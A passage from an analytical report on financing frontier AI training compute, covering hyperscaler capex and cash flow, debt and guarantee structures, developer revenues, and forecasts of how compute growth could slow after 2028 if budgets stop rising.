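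| Reserve | Change | Multiplier | Years at × 1.4 | Years at × 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | from 7 or 3.5 months to 8.6 | 1.2–2.5 | 0.5–2.7 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Larger share of the fleet | from 15% to 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 2.1–3.5 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Less precise numbers | from 8 or 16 bits to 4 | 1.5–4 | 1.2–4.1 | 0.3–1.2 |
| Lower seller margins | saving of 25–62% of system cost | 1.3–2.6 | 0.8–2.8 | 0.2–0.8 |
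| All four | | 5–86 | 5–13 | 1.3–3.7 |

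## Who pays for training systems and how much further budgets can rise

Once a developer has used up its one-off gains, training compute can keep growing at the recent pace only if someone spends more on each new system. Spending on the largest systems grew by a factor of about 2.35 a year from 2024 to 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate from Abilene's roughly $25bn, the largest system will cost about $140bn in 2028 and $770bn in 2030. Either sum is more than any AI developer has earned in a year, so other companies and their lenders have to put up most of the money.

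### From customers to chip makers

AI developers get their money from customers who pay to use their models and investors who buy shares in the hope of later profits. They spend much of it on renting computing from hyperscalers. The hyperscalers have to pay for chips and buildings before they receive that rent, so they use cash from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and software. When that isn't enough, they borrow or sell shares. Chip makers are in the most comfortable position. As the investment bank Jefferies points out in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026), they book revenue and profit when they sell the equipment, while the buyer has to earn back the cost over several years.

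Some of the money comes from AI companies' own suppliers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also planned to place $26bn of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google rents computing to Anthropic, and Nvidia makes some of the chips Anthropic uses. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have also shown interest in buying up to $5bn of new shares in Meta, one of their largest customers. That is small next to the $135bn to $145bn that Meta plans to invest this year, but a supplier that owns part of its customer loses both sales and its investment if the customer fails.

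### Hyperscalers now spend more than they take in

In June 2026, Epoch AI (2026) used quarterly filings to compare the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their capital expenditure (capex), the cash they spent on property and equipment. Exponential trends fitted to data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 showed operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow trend moved the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter.

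The forecast was right. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies had operating cash flow of $542.9bn and spent $556.9bn on capex, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The difference, their free cash flow, was minus $14bn, compared with plus $143.5bn a year earlier, and was the first deficit since 2011. It turned negative because capex doubled, even though operating cash flow grew 29%, faster than Epoch AI's trend.

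Two of the companies crossed well ahead of their own trends. The quarterly figures come from a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and those for Oracle from Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026):

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
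| Oracle | already crossed | −$24bn (year to May 2026) |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5bn (third quarter) |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1bn (third quarter) |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1bn (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6bn (third quarter) |

Without Oracle, the third-quarter deficit comes to about $26bn. Jefferies had expected $12bn.

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years of its use. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta recorded $44.5bn of depreciation in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $207bn on capex in the third. Depreciation will rise as they write off these purchases. The four companies may invest $740bn in 2026, and FactSet (2026), a financial data company, estimates that about 60% of hyperscaler capex goes on servers and processors. Written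 off over five years, that equipment would add about $89bn a year to depreciation, equal to half the four companies' annualized second-quarter total.

Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that chips last only three or four years, which would make the annual charge much larger. FactSet replies that rental and second-hand prices for the H100 and even the A100 have held up well, though partly because computing power is currently scarce.

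The five companies have already funded part of the build-out by cutting share buybacks, which fell 83% to $13.6bn in the first nine months of 2026. They still paid shareholders $50.6bn in buybacks and dividends combined, but ending all of these payouts would free less than a tenth of what they spent on capex.

### Debt, share sales, leases and guarantees

Borrowing has filled most of the gap so far. FactSet found that the five companies' debt rose by 9 cents for every dollar of capex in their 2024 financial years and by 32 cents in the twelve months to mid-2026, bringing the total to about $700bn. Four of the five could borrow much more, since their debt is no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle could not, because it has already borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment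 grade.

Large technology companies have also started selling shares again, after years of buying them back. Alphabet announced a sale of $84.75bn in June 2026, although $40bn of that mainly covers taxes on its employees' shares. Meta plans to raise up to $95bn, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), but it can't raise $60bn of that until a new class of shares starts trading in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, raised $75bn when it listed in June.

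Anthropic's listing and private placements were larger still, at more than $107bn, including about $2bn that went to the founders for some of their own shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2tn in early October, but at $1.2tn to $1.3tn after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had first planned, at a price above its target range.

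Leases are harder to see in the accounts. A hyperscaler can promise to rent a data centre for 15 years, and the owner, often financed by private lenders, then pays to build it. FactSet puts such commitments at about $820bn across the five companies, none of it recorded as debt on their balance sheets. Companies can lease chips in the same way. In October SpaceX agreed to pay about $40bn to lease chips and servers that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy.

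Suppliers can also guarantee a customer's payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems this way. A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5bn, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold, and then covers most of any remaining loss on $30bn of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part, $24bn, but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5bn that has no guarantee and ranks last for repayment.

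A similar arrangement paid for the buildings. Five projects borrowed about $15.2bn to build 1.43 GW of data centres for Anthropic, and Google guaranteed part of the rent. Together, the two arrangements come to nearly $50bn of debt. Anthropic had less than $9bn in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term, and notes that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a typical construction cost of $38bn per gigawatt, so 20 GW would cost about $760bn.

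This is good evidence that lenders will finance a system costing tens of billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence that they would finance ten or twenty, because every guarantee uses up some of Broadcom's and Google's credit, and lenders would face losses on all the systems at once if demand for AI fell. Epoch AI also wrote in August, before share prices fell in the autumn. Anthropic warned in its listing prospectus that it might not get all the computing it has contracted for if its partners cannot raise the money to buy chips.

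### Spending plans for 2027 and beyond

Amazon expects to invest about $220bn in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Alphabet has also said its capex will rise in 2027. Microsoft, however, lowered its current forecast slightly in October, from $175bn to $170bn. SpaceX, which is outside the group of five, has the most aggressive plan. It intends to spend $278bn in 2027, up from $88.1bn in 2026, mostly on the Colossus data centres.

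Financial analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027. The consensus forecast shown by Vanguard, an asset manager, has it rising from $416bn in 2025 to $777bn in 2026 and about $1.1tn in 2027, then staying between $1.1tn and $1.2tn until 2030.

The companies could pay for this path largely by themselves. Their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 implies about $724bn for the full year. If that grows 23% a year, it compares with the consensus, and with capex that keeps growing 70% a year, as follows:

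| $bn | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, growing 23% a year | 724 | 890 | 1,095 | 1,350 |
| Consensus capex | 777 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Shortfall | 53 | 210 | 105 | none |
| Capex growing 70% a year | 777 | 1,320 | 2,250 | 3,820 |
| Shortfall | 53 | 430 | 1,150 | 2,470 |

On the consensus path, the companies need about $315bn of outside funding across 2027 and 2028 and can then fund their own spending. If capex keeps growing 70% a year, they need almost $1.6tn over the same two years. Doubling their present debt would raise about $700bn, enough for 2027 and part of 2028. Share sales and leases could fund the growth for longer, but probably not to 2029, when the shortfall would exceed all the cash the companies take in. For the trend to continue, their cash flow would have to grow much faster than it has. Some of that cash flow is rent from AI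 developers, so it would fall just when outside funding became hard to get.

However, the consensus has a poor record. In January 2026, analysts expected the five companies to invest about $485bn that year, but by July they expected $730bn. They have repeatedly postponed the year in which they expect growth to peak, so their forecast of flat spending after 2027 may only reflect how far ahead the companies have announced their plans. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects the four largest companies to spend $1.8tn through 2028, about $600bn more than they generate. Nine quarters at their third-quarter pace would come to almost $1.9tn, so this forecast also assumes that spending barely grows from here.

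The wider economy sets a looser limit. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that investment grew 70% a year while the economy grew 5% in current dollars, it would reach almost 10% of GDP by early 2030.

### What the developers earn and spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40bn, up from $433m in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, but OpenAI's is growing from a higher level, with about $50bn committed for 2026.

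Anthropic's revenue is now well documented because it had to publish its accounts before listing. It took in $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6bn in the second and $17bn in the third. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68bn a year. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Most of its $104bn net loss over nine months is an accounting effect of bonds that convert into its shares, which became more valuable as the company did.

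OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its revenue figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at over $40bn in August, three times the level a year earlier. Axios reported in September that it was near $70bn, but in October a source told Reuters that it had reached $50bn and that OpenAI expected $70bn by the end of the year. These figures cannot all describe the same thing, and $50bn is the safer one to use. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

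Both American companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing, total $895.4bn. About $70bn is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and about $378bn more by the end of 2030. The first year's payments slightly exceed its annualised revenue, but it can afford them because it held $132bn in cash and short-term investments even before it listed, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that after that, its revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

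OpenAI has given very different totals for its spending plans. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years, and in February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600bn of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different things, so the second may not be a cut. But if the $600bn covers 2026 to 2030 and starts at $50bn in 2026, OpenAI's compute spending would grow only about 1.45 times a year, half its recent rate. OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since February, and the company may have raised its plans again.

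### What revenue a $140bn system needs

A $140bn system that its owner writes off over five years costs $28bn a year. If the owner borrows the money and repays it in equal instalments over that period at 5.75% interest, the rate on most of Anthropic's TPU debt, the cost rises to $33bn a year. Operating expenses add $3bn, at Epoch AI's estimate of $0.9bn a year per gigawatt. The total is about $36bn a year before the developer pays any researchers. On the same assumptions, a $770bn system costs about $200bn a year.

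How much revenue this takes depends on the developer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's gross margin was about 40% in 2025. It was as high as 85% in the first half of 2026, if computing is the only cost of serving customers.

| | $140bn system | $770bn system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $36bn | $200bn |
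| Revenue needed at 40% gross margin | $90bn | $500bn |
| Revenue needed at 60% | $60bn | $333bn |
| Revenue needed at 85% | $42bn | $235bn |

At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is enough to pay for the $140bn system in the lower two rows of the table, and OpenAI's is enough in the last row. But the table assumes that all gross profit goes to the system, while a developer also has to pay salaries and sales costs. Expenses other than compute took up about 47% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If serving customers takes another 15%, 38% is left for research computing. The 40% row is therefore the most realistic, even for a company with an excellent gross margin. To pay for the system in that row, Anthropic would need about a third more revenue than at its third-quarter pace, and OpenAI about 80% more.

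That is feasible by 2028. The net cost may also be lower, because the developer can use the system to serve customers between training runs, and the system would replace some of the computing it already rents.

No developer's 2026 revenue is nearly enough to pay for the $770bn system. Anthropic would need more than seven times its current revenue, which means growing about 1.65 times a year for four years. That would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, but almost no company of its size has ever grown so fast for so long. Its lenders would also have to decide in 2027 or 2028 whether to finance the system, well before Anthropic earned most of that revenue. If the consensus capex forecasts are right, the system would take about a third of the hyperscalers' total investment in 2029 and 2030.

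### How large the market could be

Whether budgets can get that far depends on what AI replaces. If AI is an ordinary large technology market, like internet search or cloud computing, a leading company might earn about $100bn a year from it. If the company could spend 40% of that on its main training system, it could afford one costing about $155bn. Spending on the largest system would then stop growing around 2028.

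This ceiling may be too low even for an ordinary market. Amazon's cloud business took in $46bn in the third quarter of 2026, or $184bn at an annual rate. Anthropic will pass $100bn by the middle of 2027 if its revenue grows 15% a quarter, a third of its latest growth rate.

The limit on budgets looks higher when AI is compared with labour rather than with software. The world economy produces roughly $120tn a year, and workers receive about half of it. The $500bn in revenue for a $770bn system is less than 1% of world wages. If AI systems could do a tenth of the world's paid work, worth about $6tn, even much larger systems might look affordable.

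The weakness of this argument is that developers wouldn't earn the full $6tn that their systems' work is worth. Competition pushes prices down, and most of the benefit goes to customers. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that further cuts were possible, though it said the lower prices had increased usage. If three developers kept a tenth of the value and split it equally, each would earn $200bn a year, which isn't enough to pay for a $770bn system at any margin in the table.

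Revenue in 2026 already casts doubt on the smaller estimate, but it does not confirm the larger one. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.5-fold in the second quarter and only 1.5-fold in the third. Understanding AI says demand for the company's products may be nearing saturation. But Anthropic also bought an extra $5bn of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones, which it would be unlikely to do if it had too few customers. It does not disclose how much of that computing went to research rather than serving customers, however, so the slower growth could still be a sign of weakening demand.

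### Earlier predictions that the money would run out

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. Ryan Carey replied the same year, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that this growth could continue for at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically, because the runs would become unaffordable. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser expected the trend to last a few more years at most in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They thought it might already be slowing because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties.

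They were right about that trend. Compute has since doubled about every five months, rather than every three and a half. If the old pace had continued while chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost of a run would have grown more than eightfold a year, from $40m for GPT-4 in 2022 to about $185bn in 2026. By comparison, a three-and-a-half-month run on all of Abilene would cost about $2.3bn.

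But budgets kept rising despite the slower growth. Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year, and the developers' products began to earn tens of billions of dollars. Training compute increased roughly 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which a forecaster would have missed by assuming that growth in compute would end with the old trend. Predictions of a spending limit have been more reliable about which growth rates cannot last than about the amount at which investors will stop. The analysts' flat line for 2027 to 2030 calls for the same caution.

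### Signs that funding is failing

A shortage of money would probably show first in the terms on which companies can borrow and sell shares, and only later in their capex. In late 2026 the signs are mixed:

| What to watch | Latest reading |
|---|---|
| Interest on AI debt without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5% on $4.5bn of Anthropic's TPU financing |
| Demand for hyperscalers' bonds | 2.5 times the amount on offer at a recent Amazon sale, down from 3.2 times in March |
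| Credit ratings | Oracle one step above speculative grade at S&P |
| Share sales | Anthropic sold above its target range, while other companies delayed their listings |
| Capex guidance | Microsoft's down 3%, Amazon's up for 2027 |
| Developers' revenue | Anthropic's growth slower in the third quarter |
| Rental prices of older chips | still firm in July |

Falling share prices alone are a poor signal. The Nasdaq index dropped more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, but the listing raised more money than any before it. A fall in chip rental prices would be more serious, because chips are the lenders' collateral. Lenders would then want larger guarantees from suppliers or higher interest, and at some point new projects would no longer be worth starting.

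The clearest sign would be a developer asking to postpone or reduce an order it has already signed. Anthropic's commitments offer an early test. The lenders behind its TPU systems are paying out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid around $24bn of the $34.5bn by summer 2027.

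## What happens to compute growth if budgets stop rising

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if someone pays for a $140bn training system in 2028 but nobody pays for the $770bn system needed to stay on trend in 2030, training systems would then improve only as fast as chips get better per dollar. Repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. The argument applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

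Nesov starts from GPT-4's cluster, the 100,000-H100 campuses of 2024 and Abilene. Peak speed grew 3.55 times a year across these three systems. If that pace lasts until 2028, the growth over six years is

3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000

A 2028 system would then reach about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough to complete a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP training run in three and a half months at 40% utilisation.

The $140bn and the $770bn continue the recent rise in costs of 2.35 times a year. Nesov called the first sum borderline plausible and thought that nobody would raise the second unless AI had become far more capable by then. If developers keep spending $140bn on each new system, only the improvement in price-performance remains, at about 1.4 times a year. The time needed for another 2,000-fold increase is

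ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

The ratio of the two growth rates, taken as logarithms, gives the same result:

ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 = 1.267 / 0.336 ≈ 3.8

Progress that used to take one year would take 3.8 years, so six years of growth would stretch to almost 23.

The $140bn budget and the figure of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s for 2028 are slightly inconsistent. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.42 a year from Abilene's level, $140bn buys about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2028. The mismatch arises because the growth factor of 3.55 a year is a four-year average, and growth had already slowed to 3.3 in the second half of that period. The gap equals only about half a year of chip improvement.

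The assumption that budgets stay level for 22 years matters much more. Nesov called it an oversimplification in the comments on his post. Even if AI stopped improving, more businesses would adopt it and the largest AI companies would gradually get richer. Developers would probably also train for longer once new systems arrived less often.

### Dean's reply from the supply side

Romeo Dean, the forecaster who estimated AI's share of leading-edge wafers, replied to Nesov with a calculation based on silicon instead of money. His factors for the three years from 2025 multiplied to about 3.3 times a year. Once the boom ended, the largest run's share of chip output would stop rising, and output itself could grow only as fast as new fabs opened. Dean's median estimates for this later period were

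1.3 (chip output) × 1.2 (speed per unit of chip area) ≈ 1.56 times a year

At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years, until 2045. Growth is 2.8 times slower than it was from 2022 to 2028, compared with 3.8 times slower in Nesov's version.

Dean also worked out what Nesov's growth rate of 1.4 times a year would mean for chips. Even if chip output grew only 1.2 times a year, speed per unit of area could grow no more than about 1.16 times a year, roughly half its recent pace. Dean thought chips would improve faster than that, and suggested that Nesov had overlooked a fall in chip sellers' margins. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins would save at most 2.8 of the 22.5 years.

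They also disagreed about whether world chip output is relevant to one company's training system. Nesov thought it was not, as long as the company was far from buying all the chips. Dean's calculation holds the largest run's share of output constant. If output and chip speed grow as Dean expects while the system grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, that share falls by about 10% a year and by 2050 would be around a tenth of its 2028 level. That could happen if most new chips went to serving customers, so the two growth rates are compatible.

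Dean conceded that his figures might be too optimistic. If both factors are 1.2, compute grows 1.44-fold a year and the 2,000-fold increase takes about 21 years, close to Nesov's original answer.

### Budgets after the dot-com boom

Nesov used the dot-com boom to estimate how far budgets might rise after a slowdown. The boom's largest investment projects, by the network builders Global Crossing and Level 3 Communications, cost $10bn to $14bn around 2000, or $19bn to $26bn in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, a hyperscaler could afford about $80bn of capex a year, three to four times as much.

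Nesov applied the lower multiple to the $140bn system of 2028, which gives the largest AI company of 2050 a capex of $420bn a year. Nvidia brings out a major new generation about every two years, so he allowed one training system to absorb two years of capex:

3 × $140bn × 2 = $840bn

That is six times the 2028 budget. Chips improving 1.4 times a year would take 5.3 years to provide the same gain, so the date moves from 2050 to about 2045. Budget growth of 1.1 times a year and price-performance growth of 1.4 times a year multiply to about 1.54, almost the same as Dean's 1.56. Both men considered this rate plausible for 2028 to 2045.

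The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for the date, because one relies on a single historical comparison and the other on Dean's judgement. The assumption that a company spends two full years of capex on one training system is also generous, since about half of OpenAI's compute serves customers. If the company spends half as much on the system, the date is delayed to about 2047.

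The $80bn figure, on the other hand, is already out of date. Amazon plans to spend $220bn in 2026, roughly 8 to 12 times the cost of the big dot-com projects. But if 2026 turns out to be near the peak of another boom, that year's spending is a poor measure of what companies can sustain.

Nesov expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level, rather than a steady 10% annual rise in budgets. He did not think the whole scenario was especially likely, but he could not confidently rule it out.

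### How much the date depends on chips and budgets

The table shows how long the next 2,000-fold increase would take after 2028, with the yearly growth in compute in brackets:

| Price-performance, per year | Level budgets | Budgets + 10% a year | Budgets + 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 42 years (× 1.20) | 27 years (× 1.32) | 17 years (× 1.56) |
| × 1.4 | 23 years (× 1.40) | 18 years (× 1.54) | 13 years (× 1.82) |
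| × 1.5 | 19 years (× 1.50) | 15 years (× 1.65) | 11 years (× 1.95) |

Even the fastest of these combinations takes almost twice as long as the original six years, and it needs a lot of money. In the middle row, budgets that grow 30% a year reach about $3.9tn for one system after 13 years, which only an enormously profitable AI industry could afford. If budgets grow 10% a year, they reach about $750bn after 18 years, so the system that nobody would finance for 2030 would arrive in the mid-2040s.

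The outcomes in the table are not equally likely, because flat budgets would probably slow chip improvement too. If chips improved by a factor of 1.25 a year, the earlier estimate for a constant research budget, the wait would be 34 years. Rising budgets would pay for both more chips and the research behind better ones.

### Four ways the money can fall short

The claim that funding will not materialise can mean that budgets grow more slowly, stay level, fall after a crash or arrive late. These cases lead to very different amounts of compute. In the following illustration, each starts from a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, and price-performance improves 1.4 times a year throughout:

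| Budget for the largest system | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | In 2032 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 6 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³² |
| Grows 20% a year | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10³⁰ |
| Stays at $140bn | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Falls by three-quarters by 2030, then grows 20% a year | 5 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Stays at $140bn until $770bn arrives in 2035 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

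If budgets rise only 20% a year, the compute used in the largest training run still grows about 1.7-fold a year. Developers keep their existing chips busy and move older ones from training to serving customers. Chip sellers can still sell what they make, but they have less power to raise prices. Manufacturers notice the slowdown first, because they ordered equipment for much faster growth. Fabs already under construction will open regardless of demand, so the shortage of wafers and memory could become a surplus.

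If budgets stay level, the existing fleet of chips keeps growing for a few years, because the chips wearing out were bought when annual purchases were smaller. After that, companies mainly replace old chips with better ones.

Nesov describes such a steady state, in which each AI company builds one $200bn project every two years, spending $140bn on computing hardware and $60bn on buildings, power and cooling. In his original calculation, the $140bn covered everything. Buildings last longer than chips, so at some point the company can put nearly all of the $200bn into hardware. It can then buy 1.4 times as much hardware, a one-off gain equal to one year of chip improvement.

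Flat budgets would put downward pressure on chip prices, but the possible discount is limited. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) estimates that computing without Nvidia's chips might cost at most 25% less.

Orders for chipmaking equipment would fall much further than chip sales. A chipmaker whose output doubles every year has to keep buying machines for the additional production. If sales level off, it needs only replacements and upgrades for new processes. Equipment makers such as ASML could therefore face a severe slump if AI companies stopped increasing their spending.

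If budgets crash, companies buy fewer new chips, but the chips they already own keep working. If an owner fails, creditors or stronger companies take over its chips. In the illustration, a new system bought in 2030 with a quarter of the old budget is only half as fast as the 2028 system, so the 2028 system remains the largest until the middle of 2031. Until then, the largest training run stays the same size unless developers train for longer. A surviving company could also do a larger run by buying a failed rival's data centres and connecting them to its own.

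In a crash, rental prices would fall quickly because some tenants can leave at short notice. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), reports that Anthropic and Google can cancel their computing deals with SpaceX within 90 days. A crash would also wipe out the premium for large blocks of computing available soon. The same analysis reports that buyers were paying up to $50bn a year per gigawatt for these blocks, compared with a cautious estimate of about $12bn at ordinary rental rates.

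Low rental prices for chips would help researchers and smaller developers, but they would also make new chips harder to sell, since buyers could rent old ones for less. Chip factories would cancel or postpone orders. Rebuilding supply would take years once demand recovered, and growth in the largest training runs could stay slow even after funding recovered.

Capacity can also arrive late because a company hesitates to spend or because construction takes longer than planned. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe how Microsoft sharply reduced its data-centre leasing in late 2024, then contracted more than 10 GW, worth about $300bn, in the first seven months of 2026. Those contracts will add capacity only in late 2027 and 2028, so Microsoft is short of computing capacity until then.

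The Abilene site gives an idea of construction delays. Its developer, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The Information reported that the 1.2 GW was due by mid-2026 and that the Texas grid could supply only eight of as many as 20 possible buildings. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

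Larger sites also need more builders in one place. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the construction workforce at Abilene at over 5,000. Unless construction becomes more efficient, a 5 GW campus would need about 21,000.

During such a delay, existing chips stay fully used, old chips keep their value and factories still have more orders than they can fill. Rental prices stay high during a delay but fall when demand is lacking, so they help to tell the two apart. Better chips also partly make up for the delay. A $770bn system built in 2035 would be more than five times as fast as one built for the same price in 2030. In the table, the late system even overtakes the one whose budget grew 20% a year, but only after the largest runs have spent seven years well below the old trend.

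### How the forecast has changed since 2025

Nesov soon doubted that the trend would last even until 2028. The largest training systems used about 22 MW in 2022, 150 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase every two years. Another sixfold increase would mean more than 5 GW in 2028. In the discussion of his April 2025 post, Nesov wrote that there was too little talk of 5 GW sites for that to be likely. He thought 2 GW was more likely in 2028 and expected 5 GW systems for a single company between 2029 and 2031.

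In October 2025 he still expected 2 GW. OpenAI had by then announced about 7 GW of capacity, costing over $400bn over three years, but it was spreading this across several sites and would need much of it to serve customers.

In 2026 Nesov published estimates for each year's largest models. They cover pre-training only and assume three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers:

| Year of model | Power used for pre-training | Compute (FLOP) | Growth on previous year |
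|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | × 4.6 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | × 3.3 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | × 4.0 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | × 1.3 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | × 2.2 |

Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 (3.9x a year) and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031 (2.2x a year). The second average includes the large jump from 2028 to 2029. From 2029 to 2031, compute grows only about 1.7x a year.

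Nesov's original forecast for 2028, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and his later one, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, measure different things. The first is for a system built in 2028, and the second is for a model released that year, which a developer would train on chips installed by the end of 2027. Chips available in late 2028 would train the 2029 model, with 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The system in the original forecast would perform about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months with 8-bit numbers, so by 2026 Nesov was again expecting almost as much compute for late 2028 as he had in April 2025.

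The main difference is that the newer estimate assigns pre-training about a third of a developer's chips, which may be spread over several campuses, whereas Nesov's October 2025 forecast counted single training systems. That more cautious forecast looks about right for single sites. Staying on trend would require a system of 15 million H100-equivalents in 2028, but Meta's Hyperion campus should have 3.7 million in January of that year. Hyperion's chips would need roughly 2 to 3 GW, depending on the type.

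Developers' computing fleets have grown quickly. OpenAI used 0.2 GW of computing at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Nesov now expects leading developers to have about 10 GW each at the end of 2027. To reach that, OpenAI's fleet would have to grow 2.6-fold a year from its 2024 level.

Higher revenue has made such fleets easier to finance. In April 2026, Anthropic planned to use about 3.5 GW of new TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals $30 Billion Run Rate*, which cites The Register.

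SpaceX may build even faster. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to go from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later. That is probably too high, because at their own figure of $50bn per gigawatt, the $278bn SpaceX plans to spend in 2027 would pay for less than 6 GW of new capacity. They also assume that SpaceX will rent out half of the new capacity, so its own models would get only part of it.

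Nesov expects each leading developer's fleet to reach 17 GW at the end of 2028, 28 GW in 2029 and 40 GW in 2030. This is much slower than recent growth, but budgets would still be far from level. Adding 12 GW in 2030 would cost about $600bn at $50bn per gigawatt. Renting 40 GW at $12bn per gigawatt would cost $480bn a year, about seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

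Existing contracts fall far short of this. Anthropic's commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116bn a year, enough to rent around 10 GW at that price. The estimates for 2030 and 2031 therefore depend on money that nobody has yet promised. Without it, a developer with 10 GW would need better chips and a larger share of its fleet to exceed the compute used in the 2028 training runs.

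## How slower compute growth would slow AI capabilities

If budgets for the largest training systems level off in 2028, compute will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. How much that slows AI progress depends on whether finding better algorithms requires more compute. If researchers can keep finding them on the chips they already have, algorithms will keep improving at the old pace. If better algorithms require ever larger experiments, slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs.

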